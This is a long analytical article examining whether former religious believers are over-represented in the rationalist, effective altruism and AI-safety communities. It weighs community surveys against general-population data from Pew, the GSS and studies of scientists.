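# Former religious believers in the rationalist and AI-safety communities: the explanations and the evidence

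## The communities and what is claimed about them

The rationalist, effective altruism and AI-safety communities are overlapping movements that took shape in the 2000s and 2010s, mostly in the English-speaking world. Members and critics often say that these communities have unusually many former believers, people who once personally held a religious belief and gave it up, a process called deconversion. This claim is hard to verify, partly because people mean several things by it.

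### Three overlapping movements

The rationalist community formed around blogs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American who writes about artificial intelligence, published a long series of essays on evidence, probability and self-deception between 2006 and 2009, many of them on the group blog Overcoming Bias. In February 2009 he launched LessWrong as a separate forum. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote for LessWrong, started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 and followed it with Astral Codex Ten in 2021. Readers of these sites try to reason better, often worry about AI, and hold meetups. Many live in the San Francisco Bay Area, some of them in shared houses. The movement is so young that almost everyone in it joined as a teenager or adult, already having a religious background or none.

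Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. It developed in the late 2000s, drew on philosophers such as Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, and took its name in 2011. Its members donate to global health charities, work on animal welfare, and try to reduce risks to humanity's survival, including those from AI. Many people belong to both EA and the rationalist community, though some members of each reject the other label.

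The AI-safety community consists of people who work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI, many of whom came through the other two movements. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argued that groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk (roughly, human extinction) and longtermism (the view that the far future deserves great moral weight) had merged into one community with shared values and methods. They open with an imagined computer-science student at an American research university who joins a reading group, finds the forums, and ends up building language models at a tech company. The story doesn't involve religion, but it indicates which group recruits should be compared with. Judging whether they are unusually likely to have lost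 their faith requires the base rate, meaning how common lost faith is in the wider group they come from, and the rate among students at research universities may differ a good deal from the rate among Americans at large.

AI safety has since grown beyond its original community. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces the field's early framing to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and describes how it later expanded into governance and system safety in response to critics who found it narrow and ideologically uniform. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis of funding and publications posted on LessWrong, estimates that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. An official who tests models for a national institute may never have read a rationalist blog, so a claim about LessWrong's regulars needs separate evidence before it can be applied to AI safety as a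 whole.

### An observation without a count

People mostly mention the pattern in passing. For example, a short story posted on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, contrasted a childhood of sermons and hushed youth groups with an adult community that had porous boundaries and optional meetings. One reader had no fond memories of church and could not empathise much with the story, but could see why others might. The reader wrote that "lots of rationalists" grew up in "strictly religious households", went through a dramatic loss of faith, and later met rationalism as a counterpoint.

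Another forum user noted that EA had groups for Christians, Buddhists, Jews and Muslims, and asked whether it had one for people who had left a religious community. Someone replied that EA's own survey showed a large non-religious majority, acknowledged that some of these people would have been atheists from birth, and predicted that the user would "probably find some apostates" in a local group. Another person said they would have gone to a meetup if there had been one. An organiser of the Christian group invited the doubters to its discussions, and a person who had grown up with a strong Christian identity and lost it vouched for them. The exchange shows that some former believers were on the forum and that a few wanted to meet others, but not how common they were.

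A LessWrong commenter, generalising from personal history, said that Protestant Christianity tries to control what people think as well as what they do, and that children who noticed a mismatch between doctrine and observation came to openly oppose religion. The commenter suggested that a fair part of the site's aversion to religion came from such experiences. A reader with plenty of exposure to Protestantism replied that they did not recognise the description.

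The looser idea that EA is "culturally Protestant" has also been challenged. *How receptive are different Christian groups to EA*, a forum post by an Orthodox Christian who could recall meeting perhaps two others in the movement, reports the idea along with the objection that EA has a great many Jewish members. The post also suggests a more ordinary reason for the shortage of Orthodox Christians, which is that the largest EA communities are in Protestant-majority countries such as Britain and the United States. *What Mormons get right about community building*, whose author grew up partly in Utah, likens the Mormon church to AI safety in its commitment, high stakes, urgency about new members and insularity. It compares the two institutions but does not count how many people have moved from one to the other.

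Such impressions probably spread easily. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), summarizing the findings of Ahmed and colleagues, describes close-knit networks that rely heavily on trust and reputation. People in such networks tend to learn about one another's pasts, but they are more likely to hear about a break with a church than about a childhood without one, which usually doesn't make a story.

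The rationalists' own collection of life stories is skewed in the same way. In *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story*, a thread from LessWrong's first month, the host invited readers to name the event that started them towards rationality. The invitation favours people who have a turning point to report, such as the loss of a religion. This is a selection effect, a pattern that comes from who joins, answers or gets noticed rather than from the cause being studied. Even so, the answers vary. One contributor began with noticing, at about eleven, that refusing to eat eggs conflicted with supporting abortion rights. Another began with a book on logic and recursion that baffled a second-grade class, and a former infantry leader began with statistics, philosophy and recovery from opiate addiction. The first contributor also remarked that, according to the research, people are terrible at judging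 which events influenced them, a caution that applies equally to the stories of lost faith.

### Four claims that people run together

The remark that these circles are full of former believers can mean at least four things:

1. The headcount claim: many members left a religion.
2. The upbringing claim: members had a religious upbringing more often than the population they come from.
3. The non-believer claim: non-believers in these circles are likelier to be former believers than non-believers elsewhere.
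4. The causal claim: having been religious made people likelier to join.

An invented example shows how much they differ. In a town of 10,000 adults, 8,000 grew up in religious families and believed what they learned there. Of these, 5,000 still believe and 3,000 have stopped. The other 2,000 are never-religious, meaning that their families had no religion and they have never believed themselves. A discussion club opens that attracts no believers and one in fifty non-believers, whether or not they once believed, so it has 100 members.

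| | In the town | Members of the first club | Members of a second club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still believe | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Former believers | 3,000 | 60 | 80 |
| Never-religious | 2,000 | 40 | 20 |

The headcount claim is plainly true of the first club, where 60 per cent of members are former believers. The other three claims are false. Sixty per cent of members had a religious upbringing, against 80 per cent of the town. Former believers make up 60 per cent of non-believers both inside and outside the club. Former believers were also exactly as likely to join as their never-religious neighbours. If everyone who was ever religious is counted, they were less likely to join than the never-religious, at fewer than 8 in 1,000 against 20 in 1,000, because most of them still believe and so had no interest in the club.

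Now suppose a second club in the same town has 80 former believers and 20 never-religious members. The upbringing claim still fails, because 80 per cent of the town was also raised religious. But the non-believer claim now holds, because former believers make up 80 per cent of the club's non-believers and only about 60 per cent of the town's. Former believers joined at nearly three times the rate of the never-religious. So comparing members' upbringing with that of the general public, which is the easiest comparison to make, can show no difference even when former believers are more likely to join than other non-believers.

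The causal claim is unsettled even for the second club. Losing their faith may have left people wanting something the club offered, or a taste for argument may have led the same people to leave church and join the club. Some members may also have lost their faith after joining.

Rationalist writing can contribute to a loss of faith. In *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story*, an economics student describes starting to read the blog Overcoming Bias as a serious Christian from a presuppositionalist church, which teaches that faith is a starting assumption and does not depend on evidence. One essay on the blog argued against choosing a conclusion first and finding reasons for it later. It reminded the student of a geology class that had presented evidence that the earth is billions of years old. The student had checked the creationist replies, found that scientists had refuted them, and set the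 matter aside. The student eventually became an atheist. The account credits several essays, along with unease about condemning gay friends and disgust at bad Christian arguments, and adds that such changes never have a single cause. In a survey, this student would be counted as a former believer, just like someone who left religion before finding the community, so a simple headcount cannot show how many people left partly because of rationalist writing.

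### Upbringing, belief and strict groups

The economics student grew up in a religious household, was a believer, and left a strict church. Many people have had only one or two of these three experiences.

Another contributor to the same thread was raised in a family that practised a religion, but scarcely believed and had no strict group to leave. The family belonged to a Reform synagogue, part of a liberal branch of Judaism that does not treat the Bible as literally true. At sixteen the contributor had to make a statement of faith to the congregation and, being unable to profess belief in God honestly, read a poem instead. When the contributor skipped the High Holiday services a year later, family members admitted one after another that they did not believe either, from the grandparents down, and that they had all been going along for one another's sake.

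The reverse also happens. A third contributor had fiercely anti-religious grandparents, an atheist mother and a father who was Catholic in name only, but still held a vague childhood belief in God. The contributor gave up that belief, along with belief in Santa Claus, after about five minutes of thought. Under a literal reading of the definition, this person is a former believer with almost no religious upbringing. It is fair to question whether this lapse belongs in the same category as the economics student's, but a questionnaire that covers only family religion cannot settle that. It would group the student with the Reform contributor and might miss the third case altogether.

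Membership of a strict group is a further matter because of what it asks of people. *I was raised by devout Mormons, AMA*, a LessWrong post by someone from northern Utah, lists some of the demands:

- no tea, coffee or alcohol
- a tenth of one's income
- obedience to church leaders
- scripture every day and prayer several times a day, with guilt as the enforcement
- the conviction that every other church is wrong

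According to *What Mormons get right about community building*, it is hard to be friends with outsiders in such a setting because the church takes up so much of a member's time and social life. Someone who leaves may lose friends, a weekly routine and their standing in the family, none of which was at stake in the five-minute case.

People can also stop believing without leaving their religious group. Ex-Mormons describe those who still attend as "physically in, mentally out". Others leave a group but keep their religion. Kovac (2024), in *Deconverted Hearts in a Deconverted Church*, followed two evangelicals who left the conservative Christian subculture for Churchome, a megachurch in Seattle and Los Angeles that caters to the disenchanted. Kovac counts this as deconversion too, but the two remained religious, so they are not former believers in the sense that matters for the rationalists.

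Non-believers who left a religion may differ in outlook from those who never had one. PRRI, an American organisation that polls people about religion, looked at readers' comments on an article about growing up with or without a faith. Commenters who had left a religion were more openly hostile to religion (one called Catholic schools "atheist factories") than those who had never had one. Commenters are self-selected, so this is weak evidence about non-believers in general, but it is still a reason to count former believers and the never-religious separately.

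### The explanations on offer

There are five explanations, and several could be true at once. The simplest is that these movements recruit non-believers from countries where most families had a religion, and any group that did so would contain many former believers, even with no special appeal to them. A second is that accounts of AI destroying or transforming the world work as a secular eschatology, a non-religious story of how history ends, and replace the hopes and fears that religion used to supply. Critics such as Manidis and Qureshi, in *Rented Virtue*, write of the "apocalyptic urgency" of effective altruism (EA). A third, the religious residue hypothesis, is that people keep habits of duty, giving and self-examination after losing the belief that first justified them, and apply those habits in EA. A fourth is that people who leave a church miss the congregation and look for a new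 one. The fifth is that religion plays no causal role, and that a temperament which makes it hard to profess what one doubts leads the same people to leave a faith and, some years later, to take up rationalism.

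## What surveys say about members' upbringing

The closest thing to a count of former believers comes from surveys that LessWrong readers have run on themselves on and off since 2009. LessWrong's *Surveys* page indexes many of them. Scott Alexander ran the 2014 survey and wrote many of the questions that later organisers reused. Since 2022, a person who supports rationalist meetups and posts as Screwtape has run the surveys. Turnout has ranged from 61 people in 2020 to 3,083 in 2016.

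Respondents describe their own religious views and those of their family when they were growing up. The main options are atheist (spiritual or not), agnostic, deist or pantheist, lukewarm theist and committed theist. Respondents also name the religion their family most recently practised. The table combines the 2012, 2023 and 2024 results with those in *2014 Survey Results* and *2022 Survey Results*.

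| Survey | Respondents | Atheist or agnostic now | Family committed theist | Family lukewarm theist | Christian family background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1,195 | 91.2% | 25.9% | 33.1% | 69.8% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | – | 25.8% | 36.0% | 71.5% |
| 2022 | 186 | 91.3% | 23.9% | 31.1% | 78.5% |
| 2023 | 558 | 91.2% | 24.5% | 35.8% | 70.5% |
| 2024 | 279 | 88.7% | 29.7% | 33.0% | 71.7% |

The percentages for the first two years include people who skipped the question, but those for later years don't. The 2022 figure for Christian background is probably too high, because the published answers have no entry for families without a religion.

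About three in five respondents came from a theist family in every year except 2022, when the figure was 55 per cent in a small sample. About a quarter came from a committed theist family. The pattern does not come from one unusual cohort, because the 2012 and 2023 figures are nearly identical even though the respondents were mostly different people. More than half of the 2023 respondents had found the community within the previous five years.

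Few members currently believe in God, and most of the non-believers are fairly confident that God does not exist. The 2023 respondents gave a median probability of 1 per cent that God exists, and three quarters gave 5 per cent or less.

### How many left the religion of their family

In 2023, 60.3 per cent of respondents had theist families and 91.2 per cent were atheists or agnostics. The table gives these totals separately, so it doesn't show how many respondents were in both groups, but the two totals limit the possible range.

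The remaining 8.8 per cent were theists, deists or pantheists. The share of respondents who came from a theist family and no longer believe is therefore between 51.5 and 60.3 per cent. It is 51.5 per cent (60.3 minus 8.8) if all the believers came from theist families, and 60.3 per cent if none did.

The same subtraction for committed families gives a range of 15.7 per cent (24.5 − 8.8) to 24.5 per cent. The true range is slightly wider because a few people skipped one of the two questions. For all theist families, the other years give similar ranges: 50 to 59 per cent in 2012, 46 to 55 per cent in 2022 and 51 to 63 per cent in 2024.

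The share of 2023 respondents who grew up in theist families and are now non-believers is probably in the lower part of the range. If upbringing made no difference to current belief, 91.2 per cent of those from theist families would be non-believers, or 55.0 per cent of the whole sample. But believers usually come from believing families. If that holds here, the share is between 51.5 and 55.0 per cent, or between 15.7 and 22.3 per cent when only committed families are counted.

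Even the low end implies that at least 85 per cent of respondents from theist families, and at least 64 per cent of those from committed theist families, are now atheists or agnostics. These percentages don't measure how often children from such families become atheists, because a largely atheist website attracts people who have already stopped believing, and most of their siblings who still go to church never see the survey.

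Organisers have released individual responses from several surveys, including the large 2016 one, which also asked about family religion. Cross-tabulating the answers on upbringing and current belief would take an afternoon and should replace the ranges above with an exact figure for each year, but it would not give the number of former believers.

### What the questions leave out

The surveys did not ask respondents whether they had ever believed. Family religion is only a proxy for past belief, as the Reform Jewish contributor's case shows, and the count of former believers depends heavily on how good a proxy it is.

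An example with invented rates shows how much the share of former believers depends on how many non-theists once believed. In it, 22 per cent of respondents are non-theists from committed families and 33 per cent are non-theists from lukewarm ones, which is roughly what the 2023 figures give if upbringing made no difference to current belief. If nine in ten of the first group and six in ten of the second once believed, about 40 per cent of all respondents are former believers. If the rates are six in ten and two in ten, the figure is about 20 per cent. Both pairs of rates seem possible, and the published results don't favour either. The lukewarm families add more of the uncertainty, because there are more of them and it is harder to guess what their children believed.

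"Lukewarm" is also a loose label that could describe a family that prayed at meals but skipped church, or one that went every week out of habit. The 60.3 per cent excludes the nearly 6 per cent of 2023 respondents who called their family's views mixed, some of whom presumably had one devout parent. Respondents also described their parents from memory, years later, and someone who left the religion after a bitter argument may remember a stricter household than a sibling who stayed.

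The question about family background is an even weaker guide to upbringing, because a family may have last practised a religion before the respondent was born. In 2023 about 32 per cent of respondents described the family they grew up in as atheist or agnostic, but only 8 per cent said their family had not been religious in living memory. Roughly a quarter of the sample therefore grew up in a nonreligious home but had religion in the family's past. Many of them are among the 70 per cent with a Christian background, so that figure overstates how many respondents had a Christian upbringing.

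The answers also don't show how strict the group was. "Protestant" covers both a liberal parish and the presuppositionalist church that the economics student left, and a committed family can belong to either. The more specific labels help a little (about 1 per cent of the 2023 sample had a Mormon background and 9 per cent a Jewish one), but they don't show what the group demanded of a particular child. The newest census, which ran from December 2025 into January 2026, may be less informative on this point, because the draft that the organiser circulated for comment merged the separate Christian denominations into a single "Christian" option to shorten the form.

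The most serious gap in the evidence for the causal claim is that the surveys do not record whether people stopped believing before or after they found LessWrong. One hint comes from the 2012 results, in which people who had been in the community longer gave a lower probability that God exists. Reading the site may have weakened their belief. But believers may also have left sooner, or the earliest members may have been more sceptical from the start. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

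The 2012 respondents also said how they had found the site. Among those who named a particular blog or website, the most common answers were Hacker News (a technology forum) and *Common Sense Atheism*, with 20 people each. The 20 who named *Common Sense Atheism* had evidently been reading about religion already, but they are under 2 per cent of the sample, and people who never had a faith also read atheist blogs.

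Four more questions would fill most of these gaps:

- whether the respondent ever personally believed, and how firmly
- at what age they stopped
- whether that was before or after they found the community
- what leaving cost them, if they belonged to a group that could impose a cost

The census has little room for more questions. While planning the 2025 edition, the organiser had been advised that people would tolerate about 70 questions at most, and had already failed to cut the survey to that length.

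### Who fills in the surveys

Respondents choose to take part, and most are readers more than participants in community life. In 2023, 60 per cent had never been to a LessWrong meetup, 82 per cent had never attended a Secular Solstice (the community's midwinter gathering), and 23 per cent had never registered an account. The survey may miss many of the people whom outsiders think of as rationalists, such as those in the Bay Area's shared houses. Scott Alexander acknowledged in 2012 that he knew people who organised their lives around the community and had never taken the survey.

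This could bias the figures on religion in either direction. Former believers who want a replacement for church might be more interested in meetups and less interested in the website, in which case the surveys undercount them. Or people with a story of lost faith might be more willing to answer questions about religion. Both are guesses, but comparing the family religion of regular meetup attenders with that of other respondents could help check the first, though the 2023 survey had only 77 regular attenders.

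If the respondents were a random sample of the community, the small sample sizes would give a margin of error of about 4 points either way for the 2023 figure of 60.3 per cent, about 7 points for 2022 and about 6 for 2024. The rise from 55 per cent in 2022 to nearly 63 per cent in 2024 could therefore easily be chance, and so could the rise in committed families from 24.5 to 29.7 per cent between 2023 and 2024. More than half of the 2024 respondents had also taken an earlier survey, so adjacent years are not independent samples.

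A larger survey doesn't fix this by itself. The 2016 survey was by far the largest and was deliberately extended beyond LessWrong to the blogs and forums its members had moved to, but 22 per cent of those who started it left even the question about their sex blank.

Joke answers are a smaller problem and mostly affect rare categories. The 2022 survey included a question about the probability that shape-shifting reptiles control the world. *2022 Survey Results* reports that all three respondents who gave their own religion as a form of Christianity other than Catholic or Protestant put it at 1 per cent or more. A few joke answers would barely change the share of respondents with theist families, but they could badly distort the number of committed theists, which was 9 in 2022 and 11 in 2024.

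Despite these reservations, the surveys support a modest version of the headcount claim. Roughly half of LessWrong's respondents, or slightly more, no longer hold the religion of the family they grew up in, and an unknown but probably substantial share of them once believed it themselves. The upbringing claim, however, requires a comparison with other populations, like the one *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* makes for readers of Astral Codex Ten. Half of LessWrong's 2023 respondents lived outside the United States, so American figures are a suitable comparison for only some of them.

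### Effective altruists

The main source on effective altruists is the EA Survey, which has a larger and broader sample than LessWrong's recent surveys. In the 2019 edition, 86 per cent of respondents were atheist, agnostic or non-religious. The organisers say the results changed relatively little from 2019 to 2022. The 2024 edition had 2,078 respondents but no question on religion, because the organisers rotate questions on religion, politics and diet between years to save space.

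These are figures for current religion, and they do not divide the non-religious majority into former believers and the never-religious.

The LessWrong data could partly solve this problem. In 2023, 28 per cent of respondents to the LessWrong survey called themselves effective altruists and another 35 per cent said "sorta". Someone with the individual responses could tabulate family religion separately for those people. The results would cover only effective altruists who also read LessWrong, and they may differ from those who came to EA through global health or animal welfare.

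The EA Survey could also show how many people lose or find religious faith after joining EA, because it can follow some respondents over time. Just over 90 per cent of respondents in 2022 and 2024 logged in or gave an email address, which allowed the organisers to match some people's answers across the two years. Of the matched respondents who identified as left-wing in 2022, 27 per cent had moved to the centre-left by 2024. A similar analysis of religion would need the religion question in both years, and it would miss the roughly three quarters of 2022 respondents whom the organisers could not match in 2024.

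The organisers also warn that they cannot check how representative their sample is, because nobody knows the true composition of the EA community. They suspect that less engaged people are less likely to respond. If religious members are less engaged, as a minority in a secular movement might be, the survey would overstate the share of the community that is not religious.

### AI-safety researchers

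The evidence on AI safety is even thinner. In early 2024 AE Studio, a company that also does alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and, separately, about 250 effective altruists. Respondents gave their age, gender, politics and experience, and completed standard questionnaires on personality and moral values. Most of the researchers were under 30, and men outnumbered women by almost nine to one. About 55 per cent of the researchers were politically progressive to some degree, compared with about 80 per cent of the effective altruists. The published findings include nothing about respondents' current or past religion.

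The closest these surveys come to measuring religious upbringing is a score for traditionalism, one of three factors in the questionnaire on moral values. Both groups scored low. People who had rejected a conservative church would be expected to score low, but so would people whose parents never went to one, so the score doesn't show which members were raised religious.

AE Studio also recruited through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, so its sample was close to the communities already described. One commenter suspected that the sample leaned towards junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that respondents included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and that about 80 per cent of the researchers had funding for their work. But even if the survey had asked about religion, the answers would have provided little evidence about the government testers and academic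 engineers who have entered the field by other routes.

LessWrong's surveys include a small group of people who work in or study AI. There were 82 in 2023, so the estimated share from theist families has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and the category does not separate people trying to make AI safe from people building it. No direct data therefore support the claim that AI-safety researchers are unusually likely to be former believers. The claim is based on anecdotes and on extrapolation from LessWrong's readers, whose own past beliefs the surveys did not record.

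## The view that there is no special draw

About half of LessWrong's survey respondents grew up in a religious family and no longer believe. A sceptic can accept that figure but deny that it needs a special explanation, since a secular chess club in the same countries would also include many former believers.

The base rate of religious upbringing in America is high. *Religious upbringing and childhood education* (2025), by the polling organisation Pew Research Center, reports on a survey of 36,908 adults in 2023 and 2024. It found that 86 per cent had grown up in a religion: 46 per cent as Protestants, 30 per cent as Catholics, 2 per cent as Mormons, 2 per cent as Jews and the rest in smaller groups. More than half had gone to services at least weekly as children. The share raised in a religion is lower among younger adults, at 81 per cent of those born in the 1990s and 75 per cent of those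 born between 2000 and 2006, but it is still a large majority.

If these communities have no special draw for former believers, their members should be somewhat less likely than the public to have had a religious upbringing, since people who still believe stay away. Non-believers in these communities should be about as likely to have left a religion as non-believers elsewhere.

### Astral Codex Ten readers and the American public

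The organiser of the LessWrong census has made the most direct comparison of upbringing, using the early 2025 survey of Astral Codex Ten (ACX) readers and the 2024 General Social Survey (GSS) of American adults.

| Religious background | ACX readers, 2025 | American adults, GSS 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Protestant | 39% | 48% |
| Catholic | 27% | 31% |
| Jewish | 11% | 1% |
| None or other | 23% | 20% |

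Of the readers, 66 per cent had a Christian background, compared with 79 per cent of Americans in the GSS sample. Jewish readers account for most of the difference, and the shares with either a Christian or a Jewish background are close, at 77 and 80 per cent. The groups differ far more in current belief, with about 77 per cent of readers non-religious, compared with 27 per cent of the GSS sample. The comparison therefore does not support the upbringing claim.

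The analysis is rough, as the organiser admits. A language model wrote much of the code, the organiser was new to working that way, and the write-up includes a warning to be suspicious of the results. The GSS sample was 55 per cent female and nearly 18 per cent Black, both above the national shares, which suggests that the analysis left out the weights that correct for who took part. This probably matters little for religion, since Pew's figures for Protestant, Catholic and Jewish upbringing are all within about two points of the GSS ones.

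The difference between the populations is a bigger problem. ACX readers live in many countries, while the GSS sample is American. The readers averaged 38 years old, against 50 for the GSS sample. Of the readers, 88 per cent were men, and half had a graduate or professional degree, compared with 14 per cent of the Americans. Younger people and people from more secular countries are less likely to have had a religious upbringing. The readers might therefore be at least as likely to have had one as other people of their age and country.

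The questions don't match well either. The GSS question is about religion at age sixteen, while the ACX question is less precise about when the religion was practised. Many LessWrong respondents named a family religion that had lapsed before their own childhood. If ACX readers did the same, the 77 per cent figure overstates how many had a religious upbringing, which would support the sceptic's case. The "none or other" row also combines Hindu and atheist childhoods.

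Anyone could get better figures by comparing American readers in the public 2025 ACX survey data with GSS respondents of the same age and education, although the readers would still be a self-selected sample. According to *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025), 5,975 readers took the survey and about 5,500 of them agreed to share their answers. The public file leaves out some sensitive questions and rounds ages to the nearest ten years, but it keeps most respondents' countries.

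### Non-believers compared with non-believers

The non-believer claim needs a different comparison, between non-believers inside and outside the community.

The 2023 LessWrong totals imply that 56 to 66 per cent of atheist and agnostic respondents came from theist families. The nearest American figure is for "nones", the pollsters' word for atheists, agnostics and people whose religion is "nothing in particular". *Religious switching* (Smith, Cooperman and colleagues, 2025) reports that 20.2 per cent of American adults grew up in a religion and are now nones. Another 12.6 per cent of adults grew up as nones, but 3.5 per cent of adults have since left that group, which leaves 9.1 per cent who were raised as nones and still are. So 69 per cent of nones (20.2 out of 29.3) grew up in a religion.

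On these numbers, LessWrong's non-believers are slightly less likely than American nones to have had a religious upbringing, though the gap may come entirely from how the questions were worded. Pew asked people in what religion they were raised, if any, so someone from a Catholic family that had stopped believing could still count as raised Catholic. LessWrong's question was about what the family believed. About 68 per cent of LessWrong respondents described their family as something other than atheist or agnostic, including deist and mixed families as well as theist ones. If all of these families count as religious, the range for LessWrong's non-believers rises to 65–75 per cent, with Pew's 69 per cent near the middle.

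The ACX figures allow a similar calculation. If every religious reader had a Christian or Jewish background, non-believers with such a background would make up 54 per cent of all readers and 70 per cent of non-believers. Any other split would make the second figure higher. So the share of ACX's non-believers with a religious background matches or exceeds that of the American nones, although the loose question about background inflates the ACX figure by an unknown amount.

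Nones are also a poor stand-in for rationalists, because most of them believe in God or some other higher power. *Religious 'Nones' in America* (Smith, Tevington and colleagues, 2024) found that 70 per cent did, and that only 17 per cent were atheists and 20 per cent agnostics. Most LessWrong respondents, by contrast, are fairly confident that God does not exist. The "nothing in particular" group, which makes up most of the nones, also has less education on average than religious Americans, while atheists and agnostics have more.

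A better comparison group would be American atheists and agnostics, who are 5 and 6 per cent of adults according to PBS's *Survey shows U.S. Christian population leveling off after declining for years*. The published totals barely narrow down how many of them grew up in a religion. Atheists and agnostics together make up 11 per cent of adults, and 9 per cent of adults have always been religiously unaffiliated, so in principle anywhere from about a sixth of atheists and agnostics to all of them could have had a religious upbringing.

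There is some reason to expect a figure below 69 per cent. Pew Research Center found that people from highly religious families tend to be more religious as adults, so the firmest non-believers may come disproportionately from homes with little religion. LessWrong would have more former believers than expected if the true figure for atheists and agnostics were 55 per cent, but about as many as expected, or somewhat fewer, if it were 70 per cent. Pew could calculate the figure from the individual answers it holds. For now, the evidence is against a very large excess of former believers on LessWrong but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

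Age complicates this further. Younger Americans are less likely to have grown up in a religion, which should lower the share of former believers among young nones, but those who did are more likely to have left it, which should raise the share. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

Organised atheists might be a closer match than atheists in general, since they too have chosen to join something. The political scientists Ryan Burge and Paul Djupe surveyed over 11,000 members of the Freedom From Religion Foundation, an American group that campaigns for the separation of church and state, and 2,406 non-religious Americans who were not members. Burge's article for Religion Unplugged, *We Asked Nones A Bunch Of Questions About Leaving Religion*, describes the non-members and leaves the comparison with members for later articles. Nearly half of the non-members had a non-religious father, and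 about a third had a non-religious mother. Another third were the only non-religious person in their family.

These answers suggest that people "raised in a religion" often grew up in divided households. If nearly half of nones have a non-religious father and only about three in ten grew up without a religion, some of those raised in a religion must have had a father who didn't share it, at least by the time of the survey. The members' answers to the same questions would show whether people who join a secular organisation come from more religious families than people who simply don't go to church. If they do, an excess of former believers among rationalists could reflect something common to all organised non-believers.

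### The case of elite scientists

Scientists at leading universities are another highly educated and mostly secular group, and there has been the same debate about whether their work attracts non-believers or produces them. The sociologists Elaine Howard Ecklund and Christopher Scheitle surveyed natural and social scientists at elite American research universities. According to a summary from the University at Buffalo (2007), almost 52 per cent had no religious affiliation, against 14 per cent of the general population at the time. The importance of religion in the childhood home was the best predictor of how religious a scientist was, as it was for the general population.

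Ecklund and Scheitle concluded that people from non-religious backgrounds disproportionately choose scientific careers. In a passage quoted by Good Authority, a political-science site, they call it "untenable" to assume that becoming a scientist necessarily leads to a loss of religious commitment. So at least one intellectual group is secular partly because it attracts people who had little religion to begin with. If the rationalist community recruits in a similar way, it should have fewer former believers than one would expect from its low rate of belief.

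The scientists also resemble the rationalists in having a large Jewish minority. Fifteen per cent of the scientists identified as Jewish, against 2 per cent of the public, while 11 per cent of ACX readers and 9 per cent of LessWrong respondents had a Jewish background. Such a minority may be typical of highly educated American groups. It also makes a history of strict Christianity a less likely explanation for the community as a whole. Americans who grew up Jewish are less likely to have become religiously unaffiliated (17 per cent) than those who grew up Protestant (22 per cent) or Catholic (24 per cent), according to figures from Smith, Cooperman and colleagues.

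The analogy is limited, because an academic career takes years of training and depends on being hired, whereas anyone can start reading a blog. Growing up in a home that valued formal education could help a person become a professor without making much difference to whether they read LessWrong.

### The ex-Mormon claim

A more specific version of the claim is that former Mormons are unusually common in these circles. Five LessWrong respondents in 2022 and six in 2023 gave a Mormon background. About half of the 2023 respondents were American. The table below assumes that the same was true in 2022 and that all 11 people with a Mormon background were American. The last row shows the number expected if American respondents matched the national share of 2 per cent.

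| | 2022 | 2023 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 186 | 558 | 744 |
| Americans, if half | 93 | 279 | 372 |
| Mormon background | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Expected at 2% | 1.9 | 5.6 | 7.4 |

Together, the 2022 and 2023 surveys include 11 such people where about 7 would be expected. The 2022 survey alone appears to show more than twice the expected number, while the 2023 survey shows almost exactly the expected number. If the true rate were 2 per cent, 11 or more would still turn up by chance about one time in eight. The combined result is statistically compatible with a true share of anywhere from 1.5 to 5.3 per cent, from below the national figure to well over double it.

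Even this overstates the precision. Pew rounds its figures, so "2 per cent" could mean anything from 1.5 to 2.5 per cent, which would put the expected number of people between about 6 and 9. Some respondents may have taken both surveys and been counted twice, and a few may have had Mormon grandparents but a secular childhood.

The national share is also the wrong base rate for a group of non-believers. If a quarter of Americans who grew up Mormon are now nones, roughly the rate for Catholics, they would make up 1.7 per cent of all nones. If half are, they would make up 3.4 per cent. At those rates, the expected number of people with a Mormon background among the 372 Americans is between 6 and 13, and the observed 11 is within that range.

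A survey would need around 500 American respondents to have a good chance of distinguishing a Mormon share of 4 per cent from one of 2 per cent. LessWrong's 2016 survey, with over 3,000 respondents, was probably large enough. The 2025 ACX survey probably was too, but it can help only if its answers separate Mormons from other Christians. Until someone checks the data, the claim about former Mormons is neither supported nor refuted.

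### Strict homes, founders and organisers

The best reply to the sceptic is that averages miss the most influential people. Even if typical readers have ordinary backgrounds, people from strict homes may be over-represented, or former believers may be concentrated among those who founded the organisations and run the events. These people write what others read and shape the meetups, so a few of them could give the movement a religious flavour.

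There is a little evidence for the part about strict homes, where leaving is less common. *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* (Alper, Tevington and colleagues, 2025) grouped people raised in a religion by how religious their childhood household was, based on four questions about attendance, family conversation, religious activities and the household in general. In the most religious group, 82 per cent still identified with their childhood religion, compared with 47 per cent in the least religious. As a result, people from strict homes are fairly uncommon among non-believers. Pew Research Center's *Why many U.S. adults are ‘nones’* (2025) reports that 17 per cent of nones (people with no religious affiliation) grew up in a very or extremely religious household, compared with 39 per cent of people who have a religion.

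Between 17 and 27 per cent of non-believers on LessWrong in 2023 came from committed theist families, and the true figure is probably a few points above 17. This is the strongest sign in any of these surveys that the community has a higher share of people from strict backgrounds than a random group of non-believers would.

The evidence for a link with strict religion is still weak. "Committed theist" describes what a family believed, and some families that believed firmly but rarely went to church would not have seemed "very religious" to their children. Half of the LessWrong respondents lived outside the United States, and sampling error alone could shift the estimate by about 4 points. Firm atheists may also differ from other nones in how strict their childhood homes were. These figures could reasonably make a reader who already suspected a link a little more confident, but they shouldn't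 persuade someone who doubted it.

No survey tests the claim about founders and organisers. Public life stories can't settle it either, because they favour dramatic breaks with religion. To test it fairly, researchers would select people by role, for example everyone who founded an organisation of a certain size or ran a large meetup in a given year, and ask all of them about their upbringing.

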